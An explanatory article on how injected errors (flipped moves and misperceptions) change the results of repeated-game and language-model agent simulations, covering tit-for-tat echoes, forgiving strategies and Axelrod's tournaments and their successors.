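# How injected noise and accidents change conclusions drawn from agent simulations

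## Where errors enter a simulation of AI agents

An agent simulation puts two or more AI systems into an artificial situation, such as a bargaining game, a market or a military crisis, to learn whether they cooperate, deceive, retaliate or escalate. In most recent work the agents are language models, which read a description of the situation and respond in text. Many researchers deliberately add errors to the simulated world, which game theorists call noise. Their software may replace an agent's chosen move with another, show an agent something that did not happen, or push an attack further than the attacker intended. Noise can change the results a great deal, so readers need to know where it entered to interpret a reported rate of betrayal or escalation.

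### One turn, step by step

The harness is the software that prompts the models, reads their replies and runs the simulated world. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) includes the prompts for a game in which two copies of Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, play each other for 30 rounds. Each round, the harness sends both copies the rules, the points at stake, a line about the character to play, the moves of recent rounds and the other player's latest message. Each copy reasons in writing and finishes with a line that reads "ACTION:" followed by Cooperate or Defect. The harness reads that word and then, with a probability of 10%, replaces it with the opposite one. It calculates the points from the moves after any replacement, writes those moves into the history, and asks each player for one sentence to send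 to the other.

Other harnesses handle agents' actions differently. The one in *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025) lists the legal moves in the prompt and checks the reply against the rules of the game. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) uses Concordia, a framework in which another language model, the Game Master, takes in the agents' actions and writes what each agent then observes. Harnesses also need a way to handle replies that aren't legal moves. *MINDGAMES* (2026) uses error rules specific to each game, while the harness in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) allows six attempts before the turn lapses.

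The description that the model gets at the start of the turn affects results even when no noise is added to it. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) varies how the prompt words the game, the persona and the memory of past rounds, and measures how far cooperation shifts. These changes stay fixed for a whole run, so they are not noise, but they do alter the situation the model responds to. Similarly, the prompt in the Gemma game gives a 70% chance of another round each time, which would make the average game a little over three rounds long, but the harness plays 30.

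### Three versions of the same action

An agent's intended action is the one it chose, the executed action is the one the simulation carried out, and the observed action is the one the harness showed the other agents. Without noise, all three are the same. An execution error is a random change between the intended and executed actions, and a misperception is a random change between the executed and observed actions.

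Au and Nau (2006) point out in *Accident or Intention* that a wrongly executed move is recorded and decides the points for that round, whereas a misperceived move leaves the outcome unchanged. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) formalizes the second case by giving each player only a private signal, good or bad, about the opponent's move. A false signal changes what the player does next, but the actual pair of moves is still one of the same four possible pairs.

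Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, adds that an agent can misperceive its own last action. He takes his examples from the Cold War, classing the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber in Greenland as an execution error and the 1983 Soviet downing of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as a misperception of the other side's action. He also notes that misperception doesn't affect a player who always cooperates or always defects, because such a player never uses what it sees, though execution errors can still change its actions.

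Some designs change both the move that other agents see and the move that counts in the result. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of language models play a stag hunt, in which choosing the stag earns 4 points if enough players join and nothing otherwise, while the hare always earns 2. The harness inverts every choice of certain agents before the next agent speaks. If such an agent chooses the stag, the others read that it chose the hare, along with a new justification that the harness had the model write, and the hare counts in the result. In the Gemma game, the history lists executed moves under the words "You chose", so a player whose cooperation the harness has flipped reads in the next round that it chose to defect.

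Researchers can also disturb the conditions under which agents act. In *Evolving Personalities in Chaos*, Yildirim (2026) combines a 5% chance of a flipped move with four other shocks. In 2% of rounds all payoffs halve, in 10% the reward for betraying a cooperator doubles, and each agent has a 5% chance of losing its memory of the game and a 5% chance of seeing the opponent's intended move. (The players are small evolved lookup tables; the language model only writes character sketches of the winners.) Shocks can also be planned. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) tests groups that share a stock of apples in nine scenarios of increasing disturbance. The language-model groups used up the apples so regularly that the researchers ran the longer, harsher version with people only.

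Random changes to payoffs can make agents misread each other's moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a model by Jonathan Bendor in which a player's score changes by a random amount when its partner defects. Each player must infer the other's move from its own score, so a large enough change leads it to infer the wrong move.

### The prisoner's dilemma and one flipped move

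Much of the evidence on noise comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Usually, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up with fewer points than two cooperators. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can earn more than defecting, because each player can punish the other's defection in later rounds.

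The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if no errors occur. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated so far, and then the harness flips one of A's moves.

| Round | A intends | A executes | B intends and executes | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
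| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |

In round 2, B defects in response to the defection it saw in round 1, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 3, A defects and B cooperates. The harness has injected only one error, but the record shows three defections in six moves, two of them intended.

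A misperception would leave different evidence. If A cooperates in round 1 but B sees a defection, both players still get 3 points for that round. B then defects in round 2, which seems unprovoked to A, and A retaliates in round 3. Both defections are intended, so a log that compares intended with executed actions would show no error. Only a record of what each player saw would explain them.

### What a noise design has to settle

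The noise rate, written ε, is the probability that an error affects a given move or observation. Rates of 5% and 10% are common, but a rate per move differs from a rate per round. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) flip each player's move independently with a probability of 10%, so 19% of rounds contain at least one flipped move. Errors in consecutive rounds also become more likely as matches get longer. Au and Nau calculate that at a noise rate of 10%, a 200-round match has an 84% chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds, which are harder to recover from than a single error.

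*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) argues that researchers can estimate the error rate instead of choosing it. It measures how often five models depart from the standard strategy that each most resembles, and finds rates from 7.3% for Grok 4.20 to 21.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano. A customary 5% looks arbitrary by comparison, but the measured rates are hard to interpret as pure error. A model that departs from tit-for-tat one move in five may be making mistakes or following a rule that isn't among the standard strategies.

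The effect of noise on measured cooperation depends on its direction. Noise is usually two-way, so cooperation can become defection and the reverse. If an agent intends to cooperate in a share c of its moves and the error rate is ε, two-way noise changes that share to c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)ε, which is always closer to one half. This makes a hostile agent look slightly more cooperative. Gemma, when told to be benevolent and denied messages, intended to cooperate only 28% of the time, and a 10% error rate would raise this to about 32% in the executed moves. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) uses one-way noise, in which intended cooperation can fail, for example when the agent lacks the resources, but defection always succeeds. The share then becomes c(1 − ε), and the same 28% would fall to about 25%. *A Dominant Social Comparison Heuristic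 Unites Alternative Mechanisms* also lists one-way execution errors as a separate form.

When an agent has only two possible moves, every flip is an error of the same size. With more moves, errors can differ in size. In the nuclear crisis game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), an accident moves an action one to three rungs up an escalation ladder, with odds that depend on the danger the model has reported. Errors are called state-dependent noise when their probability varies with the situation or with what the agent has said or done. Their effects are hard to interpret because a model that gets into more dangerous situations will also have more accidents. Liu and colleagues instead choose particular agents at random at the start and invert their moves on every turn until the end.

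Simulations also differ in what players know about errors. Au and Nau complained in 2006 that the literature left it unclear whether players should know that a move had been executed incorrectly. In their own setting, neither player can tell whether the other's move was executed correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant by Robert Sugden with private accidents, where only the player whose move went wrong knows it was unintended. That player can atone by cooperating more afterwards. Players may also know that errors exist without knowing which moves were affected. The Gemma prompt mentions that either player can occasionally take an unintended action, but gives no rate. Liu and colleagues do not tell their agents how many agents the harness inverts, or which ones.

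The last choice is whether an error can end the run. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an error loses a player a few points and play continues, so the players have a chance to return to cooperating. In a crisis game that stops once one side is far enough ahead, an accident that creates that lead ends the game before the players can reconcile.

### Why researchers add noise

The oldest reason for adding noise is realism. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call random errors in carrying out a choice a common problem in real interactions, and Willis and colleagues want to see how strategies hold up when conditions are imperfect. Realism is a good argument for having some noise, but not for choosing 10% over 2%, or flipped actions over misperceived ones. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) gives a more specific reason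 for the 5% execution noise it uses to test programs that recognise strategies from records of play. The noise represents the randomness and "hallucinations" of language models. In a live game between language models, adding noise for this reason would count the randomness twice, because the models' play already includes it.

Noise also makes it possible to test forgiveness, because an agent that never meets a defection has nothing to forgive. Yildirim tests it without randomness by forcing one accidental defection in round 10 of a match against tit-for-tat and checking whether cooperation returns within two rounds. A scheduled accident has the advantage that every agent faces the same one. The champion he presents in detail evolved under all five stressors but failed this test, which complicates his conclusion that chaotic conditions select for forgiving strategies.

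Injected noise can also help researchers get past memorised play. Language models have been trained on textbooks that discuss the prisoner's dilemma. When Willis and colleagues disguised the game, for example as a negotiation over trade protocols, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still appeared to recognise it and use known strategies. Strategies that the models wrote under a cooperative or neutral instruction broadly followed tit-for-tat, and those from GPT-4o cooperated with one another in at least 99% of moves when there was no noise. Researchers can learn very little from such a record, because tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that never forgives a defection would all produce it. Flipping one move would distinguish them. This test is limited, though, because textbooks also discuss noise and the more forgiving strategies that cope with it, so a model could be reproducing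 those.

### The model or the errors

Liu and colleagues provide an unusually clear example of how results can be misread. In their groups of five, a round succeeded only if at least three players hunted the stag. The groups succeeded in 97% of rounds when the harness inverted one player's action, but in 12% when it inverted four. Most of that fall came from the inversions themselves rather than from a collapse of cooperation. The researchers had kept the intended actions, which still met the threshold in 78% of rounds with four players inverted. If all five players choose the stag and the harness inverts four of those choices, only one stag remains and the round fails.

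The drop from 97% to 78%, by contrast, is a change in what the models chose. They had been reading false reports of one another's choices, and some switched to the hare. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from those reports, because the five-player games had no noise-free arm, which is a set of runs identical to the main experiment except that the harness injects no errors.

A risk seen in a simulation may come from the model's disposition or from injected errors. Disposition is what a model tends to choose in a given situation, before any error changes the choice. Retaliation after a flipped move is evidence of disposition, though the flipped move itself is not. It shows only how the model behaves after an apparent betrayal, and the researcher decided how often those would happen. Whether the retaliation is worrying depends on how often a deployed system would meet the same situation,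 which the experiment's noise rate does not measure.

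## How one wrong move spreads through a repeated game

Tit-for-tat never defects first, so every defection in a match between two tit-for-tat players traces back to an injected error. Because the players' strategy never changes, these matches are a good test of what noise can do on its own. The same players can look very friendly or very hostile, depending on how long the match runs and whether the errors change moves to cooperation or to defection.

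### The echo between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose the harness flips each move with probability ε, whether it is cooperation or defection. A's move in round t copies B's move in round t − 1, which copied A's move in round t − 2, and so on back to round 1, when both players intended to cooperate. The harness could have flipped any of the t moves in this chain. A second flip undoes the first, so A cooperates in round t if the number of flips is even.

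Let p be the probability of cooperation in one round. A player cooperates in the next round if it copies a cooperation and no flip occurs, or if it copies a defection and a flip does occur. The new probability is therefore (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and its distance from one half is 1 − 2ε times the old distance. Since both players set out to cooperate, the probability of cooperation in round t is

½(1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ).

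For any small positive ε, the second term shrinks towards zero and cooperation falls towards 50%. A lower error rate only slows the fall. The gap between the cooperation rate and 50% halves about every 34 rounds at ε = 0.01, and about every 350 rounds at ε = 0.001.

A's and B's moves in the same round belong to separate chains that share no flips, so in the long run the four possible outcomes are equally common. The average payoff is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 without noise. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, get the same average by treating the four outcomes as states and calculating how often play moves from each state to the others. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already shown that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically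 worsen tit-for-tat's performance.

When tit-for-tat players face each other, one error in a thousand moves eventually lowers their average scores as much as one in a hundred. An error during mutual cooperation starts an echo, in which the players take turns defecting. They can't end it by themselves, so it lasts until the next error, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection. Rarer errors start fewer echoes, but each echo lasts longer, and the two effects cancel out. Alternating lowers scores fairly little, since each player still averages 2.5 points. Two thirds of the long-run loss comes from mutual defection, which takes at least two errors to reach.

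### Errors that only turn cooperation into defection

Now suppose the harness can turn cooperation into defection but not the reverse. Klapwijk and Van Lange call this kind of error negative noise, and study its effects on people in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*. Under this rule, a single flip makes every later move in a tit-for-tat chain a defection, because nothing can turn the copied defections back into cooperation. A player cooperates in round t only if the chain has had no flips, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. As t grows, this probability tends to zero, and the payoff tends to the 1 point a round that two constant defectors earn.

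The table gives the average share of cooperative moves over a whole match, which is the figure that an experimenter would usually report.

| Match length | Error rate | Two-way errors | One-way errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 10 rounds | 5% | 79.3% | 76.2% |
| 10 rounds | 10% | 67.9% | 58.6% |
| 200 rounds | 1% | 62.0% | 42.9% |
| 200 rounds | 5% | 52.2% | 9.5% |
| 200 rounds | 10% | 51.0% | 4.5% |

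At a 1% error rate, one-way and two-way errors show no difference in cooperation in 10-round matches, but they differ by 19 percentage points over 200 rounds. A researcher who ran only the short matches might conclude that the direction of the errors doesn't matter. Switching from two-way to one-way errors at 1% also lowers cooperation more than raising the two-way rate tenfold, which lowers it only from 62% to 51%. With one-way errors in long matches, however, raising the rate from 1% to 5% removes most of the remaining cooperation.

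Logs can also be misleading in the one-way case. Each of the two chains in a match can have only one flip, so the harness injects at most two errors however long the match lasts. Yet at a 1% error rate, the 400 moves of a 200-round match include about 229 defections on average, nearly all of them intended. Even a log that separated intended from executed moves would show two agents choosing to defect round after round, although neither would have defected without the errors.

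The same arithmetic gives a baseline for experiments with language models. In the Gemma game, which had 10% two-way noise and ran for 30 rounds, two perfect tit-for-tat players would cooperate in 57% of executed moves. They would cooperate in 83% if the game stopped after three rounds, which is roughly the length the prompt led the models to expect.

### Forgiving some defections

The simplest fix is to forgive some defections. A generous tit-for-tat player cooperates whenever the opponent has just cooperated, and after a random third of the opponent's defections. If the harness flips one of A's moves to a defection, B retaliates with probability 2/3. If it does, A defects in return with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2. Each accident therefore produces about three defections, including the flipped move, so with a 1% error rate the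 players still cooperate on about 97% of moves.

To get this figure exactly, let g be the probability of forgiving a defection. A player intends to cooperate with probability p + g(1 − p), and two-way noise then turns this into ε + (1 − 2ε)(p + g(1 − p)). In the long run this must equal p again, so

p = (ε + (1 − 2ε)g) / (1 − (1 − 2ε)(1 − g)).

With g = 1/3 and ε = 0.01, p is 97.1%, and the average payoff is 2.97 points. One-way errors also give 97.1%, and cooperation averages 98% over 10 rounds and 97% over 200. The direction of the noise and the length of the match therefore have almost no effect on a slightly more forgiving pair, although they change the tit-for-tat results a lot. An experimenter can't tell how sensitive a result is to the noise design without knowing something about how the agents respond to a defection.

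Forgiveness doesn't remove the effect of the error rate. At 10% two-way noise, two generous players cooperate in only 79% of moves.

At the usual payoffs, a player can forgive up to one defection in three before deliberate defection becomes profitable for its opponent. A player who defects once against a cooperator gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If it then goes back to cooperating, it faces retaliation with probability 2/3 and loses 3 points when that happens, for an expected loss of 2. If the opponent forgave half of defections instead, the defector would gain on average. Molander likewise found that some unconditional generosity can repair tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation.

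A player who always defects can exploit generosity, earning about 2.33 points a round from a generous player but only 1 from tit-for-tat after the opening move. This matters when strategies compete in an evolving population. In *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation*, Sigmund (1998) describes simulations that he and Martin Nowak published in 1992. Generous tit-for-tat couldn't spread among defectors until tit-for-tat had displaced them, and it then took over from tit-for-tat.

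Noise seems to do similar damage when people play. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar report in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that it lowers cooperation when a person's partner plays strict tit-for-tat, and they recommend generosity as the remedy.

### Repeating what worked

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repairs errors without randomness. A player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

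Suppose the harness turns A's cooperation into a defection in round 1. A earns 5 points and stays with defection, while B earns nothing and switches to defection. In round 2 both defect and earn 1 point, so both switch to cooperation in round 3. The error causes three defections, which again gives about 97% cooperation at a 1% error rate.

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that the strategy succeeded in evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection, but this result depends on the payoffs. In the example above, A earned 5 + 1 = 6 points over the two rounds, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. Only B lost points from A's error. A player could therefore defect on purpose and lose nothing, and if the match might end before the second round, it would gain on average. Boerlijst and colleagues state that win-stay lose-shift is stable only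 if a deliberate defection followed by mutual defection earns less than two rounds of cooperation. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 narrowly fail this condition because the two totals are equal.

Win-stay lose-shift also does badly against a player who always defects. It keeps switching back to cooperation and averages half a point a round, while the defector averages 3 points, the same as each player gets when both cooperate. Like generous tit-for-tat, it can spread only after a stricter strategy has cleared out the defectors.

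### Accepting punishment

Contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues trace to Robert Sugden, keeps track of whether each player is in good or bad standing. Cooperating always gives a player good standing. Defecting gives it bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its opponent was in bad standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its opponent is in bad standing.

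If the harness flips A's move in round 1, A falls into bad standing. In round 2, A cooperates and B defects without losing its own good standing. A's cooperation restores its standing, so both cooperate in round 3. One accident therefore leads to a single retaliation, and at a 1% error rate the players cooperate about 98% of the time, slightly more than with the other two repairs. A player who defects deliberately gets 5 points in round 1 and 0 in round 2, less than the 6 points from mutual cooperation in both rounds.

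This works even if the players don't know whether a defection was accidental, but they must agree on what was played. Suppose instead that A cooperates in round 1 but B sees a defection. B defects in round 2 and considers this justified. A, having cooperated, puts B in bad standing and defects in round 3. B considers the matter settled in round 2, so it treats A's defection as a new offence and defects in round 4. The two keep alternating like ordinary tit-for-tat players, each treating the other as at fault.

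Win-stay lose-shift recovers from the same misperception. B switches to defection in round 2 and earns 5 points, while A earns nothing and switches too. Both defect in round 3 and then return to cooperation.

Boerlijst and colleagues also propose a more cautious version called Prudent Pavlov, which resumes cooperating only after two rounds of mutual defection. This makes deliberate defection unprofitable at the usual payoffs if the chance of another round is above about 62%. The strategy survives both execution errors and misperceptions, but it recovers more slowly. The next table shows how many defections follow one isolated error, including the flipped move itself.

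| Strategy of both players | After an execution error | After a misperception |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No recovery until another error | No recovery until another error |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 on average | 2 on average |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | No recovery until another error |
| Prudent Pavlov | 5 | 5 |

Contrite tit-for-tat recovers fastest from execution errors (middle column) but ties for last place with plain tit-for-tat after misperceptions (right-hand column). A researcher who injected only one kind of error would therefore rank it differently depending on which kind they chose, even at the same error rate.

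In their evolutionary simulations, Boerlijst and colleagues started with populations of constant defectors, let new strategies appear by mutation, and added execution errors at a rate of 0.1%. With a payoff of 5.5 for betraying a cooperator, 79 of 100 runs ended in contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it, and with a payoff of 3.5, 71 did. But the simulated players never misread a move, and the researchers conclude that contrite tit-for-tat can't persist once there are mistakes in perception as well.

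Players can also correct their own errors without keeping track of standing. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a strategy that normally plays tit-for-tat but remembers the previous two rounds. After defecting by mistake, the player temporarily does the opposite of what tit-for-tat would do. The player defects once more, then cooperates while the opponent is still retaliating, and both are cooperating again three rounds after the error. The strategy doesn't leave the player open to exploitation.

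### When players take turns

So far, both players have chosen at the same time. In many simulations, agents instead take turns, each responding to the move it has just seen. This changes which strategies recover from a wrong move.

When two tit-for-tat players take turns, each copies the move immediately before its own, so after one accidental defection they both defect on every turn until another error occurs. Win-stay lose-shift also stops working. When players take turns, it cooperates if the last two moves were the same, so an accidental defection leads to a repeating sequence of two defections and one cooperation. Each player then defects on two of every three turns.

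Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated the payoffs for 26 simple strategies in this version of the game. Cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave the other 3, so two players who always cooperated without error would each earn 200 points over 100 rounds. With a 5% error rate, two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5 each and two win-stay lose-shift players earned 106.5. The tit-for-tat figure exactly matches the prediction of the single-chain version of the echo formula.

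The strategy that Zagorsky and colleagues call Forgiver recovered best. It defects once after a defection, then cooperates on its next turn whatever the opponent has done. Two Forgivers recover from an accident within three rounds, and they earned 174.8 points each. When the researchers let the strategies compete from 10,000 random starting populations, 77% settled into a cooperative mixture dominated by Forgiver.

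That mixture is stable, but Forgiver alone is not, because more trusting strategies can enter a population of Forgivers. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds a related difficulty among strategies that look back only one round. Without errors, the same strategies can sustain cooperation whether players move simultaneously or take turns. With errors, win-stay lose-shift can still be evolutionarily stable when players move simultaneously, if cooperation is valuable enough and errors are rare. When they take turns, every strategy that sustains cooperation has to randomize after mutual defection, with a probability that depends on the error rate, and none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable.

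## What Axelrod's tournaments and their successors found about noise

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, neither of which had injected errors. It has lost most of the noisy contests since then, but most of those contests also had different entrants, and a change of entrants can make tit-for-tat lose even without errors. The losses therefore don't prove that it performs badly under noise, though people often take them as proof.

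### Two tournaments without errors

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes inviting game theorists to write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received 14 and added one that chose its moves at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Axelrod ran the contest five times. The program with the highest average score won, regardless of how many opponents it had beaten. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first with 504 points a match, just ahead of a program with 500. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have earned 600 each.

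The top eight programs were never the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds. Axelrod calls such programs nice. The lowest-scoring nice program averaged 472 points, and the best of the others averaged 401.

Axelrod sent out these results and invited new entries. This time he received 62 programs and again added one that played at random. Matches lasted 63, 77, 151, 156 or 308 rounds. Entrants didn't know these lengths, so they couldn't plan a defection for the final round. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again and won again. Axelrod advised players not to envy the opponent's score, never to defect first, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

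Axelrod also tested how much tit-for-tat's second victory depended on the mix of entrants by calculating the scores for six hypothetical tournaments, each giving much more weight to one type of opponent. Tit-for-tat came first in five and second in the other. This is good evidence that it is robust to changes in the mix of opponents, but only when every move is carried out as intended.

Luck also played some part, because several programs made random choices. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had officially come third won about 31%.

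### The first contests with errors

Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive each of its opponent's choices. That makes about four misreadings in a 200-round match, and more than 98% of matches would have at least one. The programs defected a good deal more than before, but to Axelrod's surprise tit-for-tat still won. He explains that a second misreading often ended the echo of retaliation started by the first, while many other programs were less forgiving and recovered less easily.

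A 1% error rate hurts tit-for-tat badly, but it hurts some of its rivals even more. Without errors, two copies of tit-for-tat would score 600 points each over 200 rounds, and so would two copies of James Friedman's entry, which never forgives a defection. With errors, the echo formula gives the tit-for-tat players about 493 points each. The copies of Friedman's entry average about 300, because soon after the first misreading they both defect for the rest of the match.

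*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) lists two later contests that tit-for-tat failed to win. In 1986 Donninger simulated Axelrod's tournament again with more noise than Axelrod had used. In 1991 Bendor, Kramer and Stout held a new tournament in which noise made it difficult for players to monitor each other. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly in that tournament, and the effective strategies were generous ones, such as Nice and Forgiving, that cooperated more than their partners did.

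In 1995, Wu and Axelrod tested generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift against all 63 programs from the second tournament, this time with execution errors. Hutter (2023) reports in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that, at an error rate of 1%, generous and contrite tit-for-tat did well and win-stay lose-shift did badly. Wu and Axelrod concluded that generosity is highly effective against opponents that haven't adapted to noise, and that contrition is even better against opponents that have. The conclusion about contrition depends on the kind of error, since contrite players can't recover from a misperception on their own.

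### Higher error rates and larger fields

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, Graham Kendall and colleagues organised new contests in 2004 and 2005, with and without noise. The noisy contests had an error rate of 10%, ten times the rate in Axelrod's rerun. Au and Nau (2006) explain in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* that these were execution errors.

We can learn little about noise from the 2004 result, however. Entrants could submit several programs, and Rapoport and colleagues count 223 in all. A team from Southampton University submitted 60 that could recognise one another and cooperate to raise one member's score. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) recount in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* that three of them took the top places. The team had exploited a weakness in the entry rules that would have existed even if the error rate had been zero.

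Two programs from these contests have held up well. Omega TFT plays tit-for-tat, but it cooperates twice in a row when it detects an echo of alternating defections, and it defects for the rest of the match if the opponent's play looks too random. DBS, by Au and Nau, models its opponent and tries to distinguish accidents from real changes in behaviour.

Most of the recent work uses the Axelrod library, a free collection of strategies written in Python, which *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes. In 2017 Marc Harper and colleagues used it to run two tournaments of 176 strategies, one without noise and one with a 5% error rate. Some of the strategies were lookup tables, neural networks and other models that they had trained on the game. Hutter reports that DBS won the noisy tournament but came 12th in the noise-free one, which a trained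 lookup table won.

Hutter also ran his own tests against 239 strategies from the library, with 400 rounds a match and error rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Among the older strategies, the same lookup table did best without noise, and DBS did best at the other three rates. His new program, CooperateISO, did better than all of them at every rate. It starts with a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, then switches to the best response to its model of the opponent if the expected gain is large enough.

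Glynatsi and Knight simulated 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. In the noisy tournaments, they drew the error rate at random between 0 and 100%. At 50% every strategy plays randomly, and above 50% each one mostly does the opposite of what its author intended. The top-ranked strategies in the noisy tournaments were those that did well at these higher rates. When Glynatsi and Knight counted only the 5,661 noisy tournaments with rates below 50%, they got an entirely different top 15.

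DBS appears in neither of those noisy lists, although it led at every noisy rate Hutter tried. Glynatsi and Knight remark that it ranks highly only without noise. Different noise rates explain at least part of the contradiction. Glynatsi and Knight's rates, drawn from below 50%, average about 25%, well above Hutter's maximum of 10%. Their opponents and match lengths also varied between tournaments. A claim that a strategy is "robust to noise" means little without the range of noise rates tested.

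### What changed besides the noise

Knight and colleagues ran the cleanest test of noise in Axelrod's second tournament. They kept his 63 programs, payoffs and five match lengths, but flipped 1% of the moves, or about three in an average match. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped from first place to below tenth. Only the noise had changed, so it must have caused these changes.

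The difference in entrants seems the most likely reason that tit-for-tat survived a 1% error rate in Axelrod's own rerun, but the two experiments also differ in the kind of error and in match length, so no single cause is certain. Contestants in the second tournament had read Axelrod's account of the echoes in the first. Some, including Borufsen and Paul Harrington, whose program came eighth, wrote code to escape alternating defections. Such code makes little difference in a tournament where few echoes start. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of these programs were too elaborate for the original conditions and better suited to noisy ones.

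Changing the entrants can also cost tit-for-tat first place, even without noise. Leslie Downing's entry in the first tournament defected twice, then used its opponent's replies to estimate whether cooperating would earn it more points. It soon settled into cooperating with tit-for-tat, which averaged 597 points in those matches. Six of the other nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against it. Removing Downing's program from Axelrod's published scores moves Rudy Nydegger's program from third place to first, with an average of 509 to tit-for-tat's 498.

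Axelrod lists rules that nobody submitted but that would have won the first tournament. One is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row and would have averaged 532 points. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th. The first tournament's code is lost, so its result is hard to check. A reconstruction on the blog Un peu de math put tit-for-tat eighth, but the top eight scored very similarly and the reconstructed programs don't fully match the originals.

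Knight and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the second tournament by adding entrants. Tit-for-tat still won in 177 of 209 cases when they added one strategy from the library at a time. It fell to fourth, behind two generous strategies and Borufsen's program, when they added all the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament. When they added all 209 at once, Borufsen's program ranked highest among Axelrod's original entrants, at 16th, and trained strategies took most of the places above it.

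| Tournament | Errors | Tit-for-tat's place |
|---|---|---|
| First, as held | None | 1st |
| First, same entrants | 1% misperception | 1st |
| First, without Downing's program | None | 2nd |
| Second, as held | None | 1st |
| Second, same entrants | 1% execution errors | Below 10th |
| Second, plus Stewart and Plotkin's strategies | None | 4th |
| Second, plus 209 library strategies | None | Below 16th |

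Tit-for-tat does poorly in a large modern field even without noise, so its poor showing there with noise isn't evidence that it handles noise badly. A strategy's rank with noise is meaningful only when compared with its rank without noise in the same field. Harper's and Hutter's results for DBS meet this standard, as does the 1% rerun of the second tournament.

Tit-for-tat's win also depended on how the contest was scored. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues took the original scores from the first tournament and split the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the time. The original runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, won 30%, and a program by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport won 25%. (Tit-for-tat was submitted by a different Rapoport, Anatol.) Tit-for-tat also comes last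 if programs are ranked by how many opponents they outscore, because without errors it can never finish a match ahead.

Nearly all of these contests copied Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so payoffs can't explain the differences between them, and the findings may not hold for other payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners. They also suspect that tit-for-tat would lose if the loss from a single betrayal far exceeded the gains from a long run of cooperation, though they didn't run that tournament.

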